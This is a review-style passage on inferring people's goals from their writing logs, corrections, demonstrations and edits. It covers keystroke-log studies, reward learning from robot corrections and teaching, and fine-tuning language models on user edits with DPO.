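Schoenfeld also describes research by Clement, Lochhead and Soloway on a mistake that adults make. They asked college students to write an equation for "there are six times as many students as professors", using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. The answer is S = 6P, and 63% got it right. On this and three similar problems, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers had the letters reversed, as in 6S = P.

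Taken literally, 6S = P means that professors outnumber students six to one, which is surely not what the people who wrote it thought. Interviews turned up two explanations. Some students had translated the sentence word by word, from left to right. Others had correctly pictured six students on one side of a desk and a professor on the other, then copied that arrangement into the equation. Both groups wrote the same equation, so telling them apart required a record of their thinking.

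The researchers also gave a problem of this type to 17 professional engineers, and only nine wrote a correct equation. The next day, without any discussion of the answer, all 17 succeeded in writing a computer program for a similar problem about drinks at a party. So the eight who had failed could calculate one quantity from the other but had trouble writing the relationship as an equation.

### Learning from someone else's errors

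Errors can help a learner without revealing much about goals, as they did for some 3-year-olds in the experiments with a reward in a tube. Whether an error helped seemed to depend on the children's age and on how the experimenters set up the task. Errors may help most when a child can nearly do the task already, but these experiments differed too much to establish that.

Schoenfeld argues that teachers should look for the bug in a student's method, because a student who carefully follows the wrong method is unlikely to notice the mistake when the teacher explains the right one again. That seems sensible, but diagnosing an error doesn't prove that learners gain more from studying errors than from studying flawless solutions. In both the tube experiments and the arithmetic, nobody doubted what the person wanted, so the errors were evidence about knowledge and skill.

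### From keystrokes to bursts

Everyone who subtracts 37 from 52 wants the same number, but people who write to a colleague about late sales figures may want quite different things. Researchers could test whether a record of the writing process reveals a writer's goal better than the finished text does. Before a writer starts an email, they would ask her what she hopes to achieve. One group of judges would read only the email she sent, and another would also see her keystroke log. The researchers would then compare both groups' guesses with her stated goal. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used detailed records of people writing or editing. None of them ran this test, but each is relevant to it.

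A keystroke logger records each key press and when it happened. Researchers have long used a program called Inputlog to do this in Microsoft Word. The raw log is a long list of single characters, which researchers have to group into larger units before they can interpret it.

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used 869 logs from an earlier experiment in which people edited the abstracts of computer science papers. The papers' authors had written some of the abstracts, and an AI model had written the others. The logs contained 236,033 edits, which the researchers divided into 3,941 bursts. A new burst began when the editor paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text, with some exceptions, such as a pause in the middle of a word.

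They described each burst by twelve numbers covering the pauses, the number of edits, the movement of the cursor, the mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and whether the change affected a word, a phrase, or a sentence or more. A clustering algorithm then sorted similar bursts into 16 groups. The researchers named each group based on its averages and arranged the groups into four families: expansion (28% of bursts), pruning (23%), substitution (30%) and restructuring (19%).

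These names describe what happened to the text. Da Silva and colleagues deliberately avoided guessing at the editor's state of mind. If Maya's log went through the same procedure, deleting her threat would probably count as pruning, whatever her reason.

The logs did show a change of approach among editors with at least a master's degree. When they knew that AI had written an abstract, restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and substitution rose by 19. With human-written abstracts, knowing the source had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text, which is plausible, but the logs don't record editors' reasons. An editor might also leave the structure of AI text alone because they expect it to be well organised already.

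The experiment could not have shown whether logs reveal people's goals, because all the editors had the same incentive to produce an abstract that reviewers would accept. It also did not test whether someone could have spotted the editors' change of approach by comparing the abstracts before and after editing.

### ScholaWrite

In *SCHOLAWRITE*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded ten computer science graduate students at an American university writing their own papers from November 2023 to February 2024. The students worked in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, and a browser extension saved how each key press changed the text. This produced 61,504 writing actions from five papers. The small number of volunteers may partly reflect the privacy risks of sharing raw keystrokes.

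Two members of the research team then labeled each stretch of writing in the logs with one of 15 intentions. These cover planning, such as jotting down ideas; implementation, such as writing sentences and adding figures or citations; and revision, such as fixing grammar, improving clarity and correcting numbers. Writing new text accounted for 57% of actions, followed by improving clarity at 11.5%. More than half of all sittings involved at least three intentions.

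Le and colleagues compared two annotators' labels for 1,000 keystrokes and found a weighted F1 score of 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable for a task with 15 labels. But both annotators were labeling other people's keystrokes, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about the writer. Le and colleagues don't report asking the writers to check the labels.

The labels also concern fairly small aims. "Clarity" indicates what a writer wanted from a sentence, but not whether the paper is meant to settle a dispute or impress an employer. The labelling rules would also hide much of what makes Maya's log interesting. Any writing and rewriting before a sentence is finished counts as text production. After that, a change that keeps the meaning counts as revision, and a change that alters it counts as implementation. Maya altered the meaning when she replaced her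 threat with a polite request, so typing the threat and typing the request would probably both count as text production, and her change of mind would have no label of its own.

Le and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict a writer's next intention. Each model received the text just before an edit and had to choose the label for what came next. The table shows weighted F1 scores before and after training on most of the labelled data.

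| Model | Before training on ScholaWrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.64 |

GPT-5's score is less impressive than it looks. Since 57% of the actions are text production, a program that always guessed "text production" would score about 0.42 on data with the same mix of labels. BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older models, clearly beat that after training. But the models' task is harder than the annotators', who could look at what the writer did next. A writer often has several reasonable ways to continue, so a wrong prediction may still have been sensible.

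Although the training labels came from process traces, the models received only the current text when predicting, not the document's history. The experiment therefore shows that recorded processes can help a model guess what writers do next, but not that a particular text's history reveals its writer's aim better than the text itself does.

Le and colleagues also had Llama revise four abstracts by itself. It took 100 steps on each, predicting an intention at every step and then acting on it. After training on ScholaWrite, Llama used a wider range of intentions and switched between drafting and revising in a more human-like way. But it carried out its predicted intention correctly in only about 16 of the 100 steps on average, compared with 38 for the untrained version. All three human judges favoured the untrained version on fluency, coherence and similarity to human writing.

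### Feedback with and without the log

Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas (2025) directly compared finished texts with records of the writing process in *Can You See Me Think?*. They collected essays from 52 undergraduates who were not native speakers of English and had 20 minutes to write. A language model, Gemini Flash, gave feedback on each essay twice. It first received only the final text, then also received snapshots of the essay in progress and a log that saved what the student had written before using the backspace key.

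Each time, the model scored the thesis, organisation, language and engagement with the topic from 1 to 5. Zafar and colleagues report that access to the process significantly raised the score for organisation, by an average of half a point, and made no significant difference to the other three. But their figures are inconsistent. They define the difference as the first score minus the second in one place and the reverse in another, so it isn't clear which score was higher. For the thesis, they report an average difference of 0.18 points with a p-value of 1, which in an ordinary two-sided test would mean no difference at all.

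The written feedback differed too. Of the 52 comments based on the log, 12 mentioned how the student had revised the essay, while none of the comments based on the final essay did. This is unsurprising, since the model could not describe revisions it hadn't seen, and the instructions for the second round invited it to consider them.

It then had to interpret the students' behaviour in a separate set of comments. Zafar and colleagues checked some of these comments against the logs and found that the pauses and deletions they mentioned had happened. The logs could not show whether the interpretations were right. The comments on 46 of the 52 essays referred to uncertainty. Perhaps nearly all the students were uncertain, but someone writing quickly in a second language may also delete a word because of its spelling. A diagnosis given to almost every student also does little to distinguish between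 them. Zafar and colleagues did not ask the students what they had been thinking or what they wanted their essays to achieve.

### What writers made of their own logs

In a study of the text editor IRIS by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), writers could challenge how their activity was interpreted. IRIS logs keystrokes and shows writers the history of their documents. It sorts their activity using Flower and Hayes's 1981 model, which divides writing into planning, putting ideas into words, and reviewing. A long pause before a burst of typing counts as planning, fast typing with few pauses as putting ideas into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. A language model answers questions about the history and cites the changes that support its answers.

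Fourteen creative writers tried an early version of IRIS for about half an hour each. Another 11 used a later version over one to three weeks, in 74 sessions, and then discussed it in interviews. The texts averaged 1,952 words, and IRIS stored an average of 879 versions per writer.

The history often reminded writers of things the final text no longer showed. They could look up abandoned words, see which passages they had rewritten most, and notice pauses they had forgotten. One writer remembered a deleted passage and took the deletions as a sign of what they had liked and disliked. Another recognised the passages with darker highlighting, which marked more edits, as the places where they had struggled.

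But the same keystrokes could mean different things. IRIS treated long pauses as planning, and one writer wondered how much of that time was necessary and how much was procrastination. Another had often heard from writing teachers that editing while drafting was a bad habit, and the graph of their keystrokes at first seemed to prove that they did it. They then decided that they had mostly been "testing out words", which is part of drafting and which a rule that counts deletions can't distinguish from editing.

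The language model also described one writer's aims as more elaborate than the writer remembered. According to its description, the writer was making a science-fiction idea easy to follow while giving a character a coherent reason to care about a flier. The writer said they had only been thinking about setting up why the character was going to a birthday party. They conceded that the model's version was "technically" right, since the passage did both things. But a passage can do things its writer wasn't trying to do, and the log recorded only the typing, not the writer's intentions.

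Zhou and colleagues conclude that keystroke traces don't capture intentions or rhetorical goals (the effects a writer wants to have on readers). They didn't compare IRIS with a system that had only the final text, so they can't say how much the history helped. They do show that the history gave writers something to recognise or dispute.

Even the writers' agreement is weak evidence that an interpretation was right. One participant had only a rough idea of the answer to a question about their own process, but "definitely" agreed with the system's answer after reading it. The writer of the birthday party scene found the grander account encouraging and wondered whether they were a better writer than they had thought. People may sincerely adopt a flattering explanation of their own behaviour after reading it, so researchers who want to check such explanations would do better to ask writers for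 their own before showing them the system's.

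## Corrections compared with demonstrations and comparisons

When Maya deletes a threat and writes a polite request, both versions are hers, so either might reflect something she wanted. If she corrects a machine's work, only the change comes from her. Roboticists infer reward functions from such changes. Several teams have compared correcting a machine with teaching it by demonstrating the task, choosing between two attempts, or stopping it.

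### One push on a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup across Maya's desk and is about to pass close to a vase. She pushes the arm away, and it continues on a wider, slower path. Assume that she cares about only two features of a path and that its reward is their weighted sum:

r(path) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance from the vase

| | Speed (cm/s) | Distance from the vase (cm) |
|---|---|---|
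| The machine's path | 50 | 10 |
| The corrected path | 40 | 30 |

If Maya preferred the corrected path, its reward must be at least as high as that of the machine's path. Writing w for the list of weights, this means that

w · (features of corrected path − features of machine's path) ≥ 0

The corrected path is 10 cm/s slower and 20 cm further from the vase, so −10w₁ + 20w₂ ≥ 0, or w₁ ≤ 2w₂. If both weights are positive, we can scale them to add up to 1 without changing which path she prefers. The correction then rules out every speed weight above 2/3, but the speed weight could still be 0.6, which would make her fairly impatient, or 0.1.

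This inequality assumes that Maya doesn't make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the correction makes high speed weights less likely but does not exclude them. With a speed weight of 0.7, the corrected path is worth 1 unit less to her than the machine's. If β is 1 and her only options are to make this correction or leave the arm alone, she would still make the correction 27% of the time. With a speed weight of 0.9, the corrected path is worth 7 units less, and she would make the correction 0.1% of the time.

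The robot can learn more by also considering the pushes Maya didn't make. Jeon and colleagues describe how this works. Maya touches the arm at only one moment, so the robot must first work out the whole path she wanted. It takes its original path, keeps the start and end in place, and bends the rest smoothly to pass through the point she pushed the arm to. It can do the same for any other push and compare the resulting paths.

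Suppose a harder push would have produced a path with a speed of 30 cm/s and a distance of 40 cm. If Maya preferred the path she got, then 10w₁ − 10w₂ ≥ 0, so the speed weight is at least 1/2. Together with the earlier limit, this means the weight is between 1/2 and 2/3. But the new limit holds only if she could have pushed harder and chose not to. If the arm was stiff, or she was afraid of spilling the drink, the robot can't infer the new limit from her push.

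### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as a "reward-rational choice", meaning that the person picks, more or less reliably, the option that leads to the highest reward. To use feedback this way, a robot needs the set of options the person had and the behaviour each one corresponds to. It needs the corresponding behaviours because it can compute the reward of a path, but not of a push or a button press.

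| What Maya does | What she could have done instead | What this implies if she never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths (comparison) | Pick the other | Her choice is at least as good as the other path |
| Guides the arm along a whole path (demonstration) | Guide it along any other path | Her path is at least as good as every other |
| Pushes the arm (correction) | Push it in any other way | The resulting path is at least as good as those from other pushes |
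| Switches the arm off | Let it continue | Staying in place is at least as good as finishing the path |

Stopping the arm shows that Maya disliked what was about to happen, but not what she would have liked instead, which can be something the robot has never observed. People tend to praise or scold a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected, so when Maya scolds the robot, it has to guess what she expected.

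Jeon and colleagues compare corrections, demonstrations and comparisons in a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal and can walk around a rug or across it. If a person compares two routes and picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice rules out rewards that favour walking on it. Both routes reach the goal, so the choice reveals nothing about whether the goal matters. A demonstration does, because the person could have taken a route that never got there. A correction is about as informative as a demonstration on everything except the goal, which the robot would have reached without being corrected.

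An observer can combine different kinds of feedback, multiplying their likelihoods if the pieces are independent given the reward. The kind of feedback someone chooses may also be informative. If Maya switches the arm off when she could have pushed it, perhaps no push would have been good enough.

In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues used an algorithm to choose between requesting a demonstration and requesting a comparison. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions, with ten rounds of questions for each. Demonstrations were better early on, when the algorithm had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later. However, the simulated people never made mistakes.

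### When demonstrators make many mistakes

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when people do make mistakes. They simulated people with different values of β and, for each kind of feedback, measured how much information an algorithm could get from its best question. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low, even though the simulated people were equally reliable at both.

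A small example shows why. Suppose Maya has one of four goals, all equally likely. Each goal makes a different route worth 1 to her and every other route worth 0. Another 12 routes are worth 0 whatever her goal. In a demonstration she chooses from all 16 routes, while in a comparison she chooses between two of the four that could be worth 1.

| β | Information from one demonstration | Information from one comparison |
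|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits |

With β at 5, Maya usually demonstrates the route she wants, which can identify which of the four goals she has. With β at 1, she picks one of the 12 irrelevant routes 68% of the time, and the observer then learns nothing. The comparison prevents this by leaving out the irrelevant routes, but whoever asks the question has to know which routes might matter.

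An observer also has to know roughly how reliable Maya is. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose she makes a mistake that costs her 2 units of reward. The model then gives her choice, under her true goal, a probability of at most

exp(−assumed β × 2)

This is 0.14 if the observer assumes β is 1, but 0.00005 if the observer assumes β is 5. An observer who assumes too high a β can therefore almost rule out the true goal after a single mistake. An observer who assumes too low a β only remains more uncertain than necessary.

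In practice, people may also be less reliable at demonstrating than at comparing. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made it hard to demonstrate a good route, but people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. Estimating β from each person's other answers improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations. It helped even more when the algorithm could also choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

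The experimenters deliberately made demonstrating difficult, so the study doesn't show that people are generally better at comparing than demonstrating. It also didn't include corrections. Pushing a robot arm might be harder than comparing but easier than demonstrating, since Maya doesn't have to produce a whole path but must decide how far to move the arm.

### A simulation with six kinds of feedback

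Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did include corrections, but all the feedback came from software. They tested six kinds:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 examples in each of ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They trained a model to predict rewards from this feedback, then trained an agent to maximise the predicted rewards. The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the most common kind in such training, had no consistent advantage.

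This ranking is a weak guide to what people should do. A simulated description contains the average true reward of a group of situations, which a person couldn't report. The demonstrations and corrections came from expert programs whose behaviour was good but not necessarily the best possible. Metz and colleagues consider this mismatch the main limitation of their method. They also used the same number of examples for every kind of feedback, but a person can answer many comparisons in the time it takes to demonstrate a difficult task.

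The comparison between demonstrations and corrections is more useful because both used the same expert runs and differed in the worse run paired with them. To make a correction, the software started an expert in the same situation as a weaker program and paired the expert's run with the weaker program's attempt. To make a demonstration, it paired the expert's run with random behaviour.

Neither corrections nor demonstrations were consistently better across the environments, although someone who thinks that mistakes are informative might expect the real attempt to be more useful. Metz and colleagues found that random behaviour worked better than other imperfect runs as the inferior half of a demonstration pair. Adding moderate errors to the feedback sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors kept the model from relying too heavily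 on pairs whose two halves hardly differed.

The reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections also matched the true reward less closely than the others did. Yet some agents trained with them performed well, including a simulated humanoid that came close to the expert's level. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the goal.

### What the 2026 proofs assume

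*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down a reward function further than demonstrations, corrections or stops can. The proofs assume unlimited feedback from someone who never makes mistakes, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

Under those assumptions, every kind of feedback amounts to a set of comparisons. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. A correction shows that one path is at least as good as one other from the same starting point, and a stop is a comparison between continuing and staying in place. Someone who can compare any two paths can provide all of this information, so comparisons can rule out at least as many possible goals as the other kinds of feedback.

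To prove that comparisons leave fewer possible goals than demonstrations or corrections do, Larian and colleagues need a comparison that the other kind of feedback can't supply. Demonstrations can't show which of two paths is better when both are worse than the best one. Someone who always goes to café A, for example, never reveals whether they prefer B or C. Corrections can't compare paths that start in different places. Maya might prefer a careful trip from the kitchen to a fast trip from the door, but she can't turn one into the other by pushing the arm.

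This advantage over corrections disappears if the arm always starts from the same place. According to the appendix, the advantage requires at least two starting points, and the corrections must not already imply how some path from one compares with some path from the other. The proofs for demonstrations and stops also assume that some comparison is missing.

Someone also has to choose which paths to compare. The proofs allow comparisons between any two paths the robot could take, including absurd ones, and don't account for the time needed to answer. They also assume the person can improve any of these paths through corrections. In practice, Maya can correct only what the robot does while she is watching. If it never goes near the vase, she has no reason to push it away.

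In one small grid, Larian and colleagues found that with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest rewards consistent with the feedback and stops left the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Corrections overtook demonstrations, presumably because a correction can rank two imperfect paths, while an error-free demonstration shows only that the best path is better than the rest.

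In another test, a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. Larian and colleagues drew the feedback at random, then measured how well the robot did in layouts it hadn't seen. It did better after learning from stops than from comparisons. The stops usually came just before the robot entered the lava, and avoiding lava mattered most in this task. Many comparisons were uninformative because two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

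When an algorithm that already knew the true reward picked the feedback, the robot performed almost perfectly after learning from any one of the four kinds. Designers who don't know what people want can't choose questions this way. Corrections have a practical advantage here, because people tend to intervene when something they care about is at stake. Maya pushed the arm away from the vase without anyone first having to guess that it might matter to her.

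Larian and colleagues also prove that an observer may need feedback from more than one environment, whatever kind of feedback it is. If all the paths across Maya's desk are equally noisy, for example, neither her corrections nor her comparisons will show how much she dislikes noise.

### Demonstrations made to teach

All the demonstrations so far came from people or programs that were only trying to do the task well. But people often behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. The best argument for polished demonstrations is that a teacher can remove much of the ambiguity that an ordinary expert leaves.

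In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned it if a partner watching them could work out which goal was right. Often there were two equally short routes, such as right then up or up then right, but one of them initially looked like a route to a different goal. For the two goals where one route was more revealing, those teaching a partner took it in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

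In a second experiment with another 60 people, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and stepping on each colour was either safe or lost them two points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. An observer who took these movements for ordinary behaviour might have thought the person was lost.

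Ho and colleagues explain this with a model of a teacher who thinks about what an observer would conclude. The teacher chooses a path with probability

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

where a larger α means that the teacher more consistently chooses the most revealing path. Suppose Maya can reach a goal by two equally long routes, and one of them crosses an orange tile. If she is just doing the task and orange is safe, she crosses it half the time. If orange costs two points and her β is 1, she avoids it 88% of the time. An observer who knows this and starts with even odds can work out how likely orange is to be safe from either route. The table shows how she would behave if she used those conclusions to teach, with α at 2.

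| | Crosses the tile when it is safe | Avoids the tile when it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 50% | 88% |
| Teaching | 83% | 92% |

If Maya is just doing the task and goes round the orange tile, an observer can be only 64% sure that the tile is dangerous, because she might have gone that way by chance. If the observer knows that she is teaching, the probability is 85%, because she would probably have crossed a safe tile to show that it was safe.

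Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded routes from the second experiment to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every route as an attempt to just do the task. It still learned the values of the tiles more accurately from people who were teaching than from people who were only doing the task, so a robot can benefit from teaching without being programmed to recognize it.

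### Why teachers take detours

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which explains why someone would teach this way. They describe a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The person's best strategy depends on what the robot will learn and do afterwards, so an efficient demonstration isn't always the best one.

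Suppose crossing a safe orange tile takes Maya one extra move. If she is alone, she has no reason to do it. But if a robot will then make 100 trips for her, and knowing that orange is safe can save it two moves on each, her detour could save 200 moves. The robot does best if it recognises that she may have taken the detour for its benefit, since it otherwise has to explain why she wasted a move.

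This is why some of the earlier results about flawless performances don't apply to teachers. A regular at café A showing a friend around could take them to B, say it is nearly as good, and walk past C. Neither visit would be a mistake, and the friend would learn the ranking without watching anyone choose a bad café.

But a demonstrator can teach only what they know they want and think the observer needs to learn. If Maya has never thought about the vase, she won't plan a demonstration around it, though she may still push the arm away when it gets close. *Show or Tell?* reports that when teachers and learners perceived a task differently, demonstrations held up better than verbal explanations but were less likely to convey nuances.

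### Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary performer

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) measured what observers lose when they don't realise that someone is teaching. New participants each watched one of the 464 routes from the coloured-tile experiment and judged which colours were safe. Some read that the person knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. The experimenters varied who read this independently of whether the person had really been teaching.

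The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the person had been teaching, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told that the person was teaching. If an observer would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the first effect would raise this to about 78% and the second to about 73%. Observers were therefore less accurate when they mistook a teacher for an ordinary performer, but the drop was much smaller than when nobody was teaching.

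The opposite mistake, assuming that Maya is teaching when she isn't, could be worse. If she avoids the orange tile by chance, the observer will be 85% sure that it is dangerous when the evidence supports only 64%. An observer who assumes she isn't teaching when she is will be less sure than they could be, but not overconfident. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where a person and a robot share the same reward, it is safer for a robot that might be wrong about the person to assume that they are not teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this result.

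The people who watched the coloured tiles didn't clearly suffer from the mistake that Milli and Dragan warn about. Telling them that someone was teaching seemed to help whether or not it was true, since Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between what observers were told and whether the demonstrator was really teaching. Perhaps the instruction made people pay closer attention, or they could recognise in other ways when a route was deliberate.

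Teachers often give such clues. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that someone demonstrating how to tie shoelaces slows down, exaggerates movements, and pauses at or repeats the important steps. An observer could use these signs to estimate whether the person is teaching instead of assuming it from the start. But someone struggling with their laces also slows down and repeats steps, so the record alone may not show whether the person is teaching.

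The same problem can arise with corrections. Suppose Maya would be happiest if the arm passed 30 cm from the vase, but she pushes it to 40 cm to make her preference clear. A robot that takes the push literally will conclude that she prefers 40 cm at 30 cm/s to 30 cm at 40 cm/s, and that her speed weight is at most 1/2. Her speed weight is actually higher, so the robot will carry her cups more slowly than she wants.

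## Learning from the edits people make to a model's text

Language models get corrections far more often than robot arms, which people can push only when standing beside them. People who ask a model for an email or a summary often fix the draft before they use it. They do this for their own benefit, so nobody has to pay them, and the software can save the request, the draft and the final version. Some training methods use only the final version and others also use the draft, so comparing the two kinds can test whether a flawed attempt and its correction reveal more than the finished text.

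### One email, three signals

Maya asks a language model to write to her colleague for the sales figures she needs by Friday. The model drafts "Please send the overdue sales figures by Friday." She changes this to "Could you send the sales figures by Friday?" and sends it. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a record like this contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately.

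The developer can ignore the draft and use Maya's version as an example to imitate, training the model to make that version more probable as a response to her request. The words she left alone, such as "figures", then count as much as the words she chose, such as "could you".

The two versions also form a preference pair, meaning two outputs for the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without first building a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, and tries to raise this probability:

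P(edit beats draft) = σ(β × [log(π(edit) / π₀(edit)) − log(π(draft) / π₀(draft))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Before training, the two models are the same and the result is 0.5. Suppose β is 1. If training doubles the probability of Maya's version and halves that of the draft, the result rises to 0.8. It rises by the same amount if training halves the probability of Maya's version and cuts that of the draft to an eighth of its starting value. DPO widens the gap between the two versions, but it can leave the model less likely to write either of them.

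Finally, the amount of editing can serve as a penalty in training. The usual measure is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Not counting punctuation, Maya made three changes: she replaced "please" with "could", inserted "you" and deleted "overdue". Dividing by the draft's eight words gives a penalty of 0.375. A developer can train one model to predict this penalty and then train the writing model to produce drafts with a low predicted penalty. The penalty does not show which words Maya disliked or how much they mattered to her. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" would have produced a penalty only a third as large, although a wrong deadline is a worse mistake than a curt tone.

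### Annotators' edits and written preferences

Developers of large models already collect edits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators chose the better of two responses and sometimes improved it, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback. The improved version was then ranked above the two original responses.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) trained a model to edit responses. When trained only to imitate human edits, the model often returned the response unchanged, which the human editors had not done. *HelpSteer3* therefore also trained it on preference pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or an unchanged copy.

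Annotators edit answers that they don't need themselves. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) instead tried to put into words the preferences of users who edit text to suit themselves. After each edit, their system prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points". When a new document arrives, the system looks up the most similar earlier ones and follows the descriptions it stored with them. The language model never changes, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

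GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. For example, news articles had to become stories for young children, and Wikipedia pages bullet points. Over 200 documents, the system reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. If it had been given the true preferences, it would have reduced editing by 86% and 94%.

Some of the system's descriptions of the user's preferences were partly wrong. For abstracts of research papers, the user wanted the style of a tweet, with foreshadowing and emojis. Near the end of the experiment, the system still described this as a taste for "whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", although bullet points were not part of the preference. Applying a description too widely was worse. A simpler system that inferred one preference from the early edits and used it for every document increased the editing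 of summaries by 35%.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to guide an AI agent that organises seminars. The agent turns a user's changes into written policies, email templates and conditions under which it must stop and ask. In the paper's example, an organiser lets one speaker present over Zoom, and the agent adds a policy that allows Zoom whenever speakers request it. The organiser may have meant to make an exception only for that professor, which would make the policy wrong, but he can see it and change it. Ten people tried the system over two days and became more comfortable with handing over tasks, though this does not show that the policies matched what they wanted.

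### When editors fix only part of a draft

An edited text can still be far from what the user wants. Maya might delete "overdue" and leave an opening that she finds stiff, because she is in a hurry. Misra and colleagues asked what a model can learn from such edits, and they needed an assumption that links edits to preferences. For any two texts A and B, they assume that

P(user turns A into B) / P(user turns B into A) = π*(B) / π*(A)

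where π* is an ideal model, one that writes texts needing little editing without straying too far from the original model. They call this the balance equation. If the ideal model would write the polite email nine times as often as the curt one, Maya turns curt emails into polite ones nine times as readily as she does the reverse.

From this they derive that drafts and edits fit the Boltzmann-rational model. The data look as if Maya had chosen between the two texts, with occasional errors, and preferred texts that would need less editing. DPO assumes that people choose this way, so the balance equation justifies using DPO on edits.

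The equation allows for small edits and mistakes, but not for the way effort affects which edits people make. Suppose Maya likes an email equally well with or without a closing sentence. Deleting the sentence takes a second and writing one takes a minute, so she deletes it 30% of the time when it is there and adds it 3% of the time when it isn't. According to the equation, the ideal model would leave the sentence out ten times as often as it included it. A model trained on her edits would become terser than she wants.

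Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of turning it into the best possible response. Thorough editors have a high γ, and people who fix only part of a draft have a low one. After one round of editing,

distance from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

At most 20% of the distance remains when γ is 0.8, but as much as 90% may remain when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates edited texts can keep whatever faults the editors left, and more edits of the same kind won't remove those faults.

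The guarantee for preference learning depends on how well the drafts and edits cover the texts the trained model writes, not on γ. Suppose each draft has five faults and each editor fixes two. A model trained to imitate the edited texts learns to write texts with three faults. If it is instead trained to prefer each edited text to its draft, it learns that the version with fewer faults is better, and it may learn to avoid all five because different editors fix different faults. But if the model starts to write texts unlike any of the drafts and edits, the pairs provide little guidance on whether those texts are good.

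### The edited text alone, or the draft as well

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues used the same kinds of task as Gao and colleagues. One language model wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and another, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the users who edited them. Each type of document had a hidden list of preferences. Thorough editors applied the whole list, while partial editors applied a random part of it each time. The joint method in the table adds the two kinds of training, with a weight that sets how much imitation counts.

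After training, the model wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table shows the average amount of editing per word of the draft, so lower numbers are better. A value above 1 means the editor made more changes than the draft had words.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
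| Imitation (edited text alone) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO (draft and edit) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation cut the amount of editing almost in half when the training data came from thorough editors, but hardly helped when it came from partial editors. The theory predicts this difference. DPO did somewhat better than imitation with partial editors, but imitation's results varied so much across three runs that the gap could be chance. The joint method did much better than either DPO or imitation.

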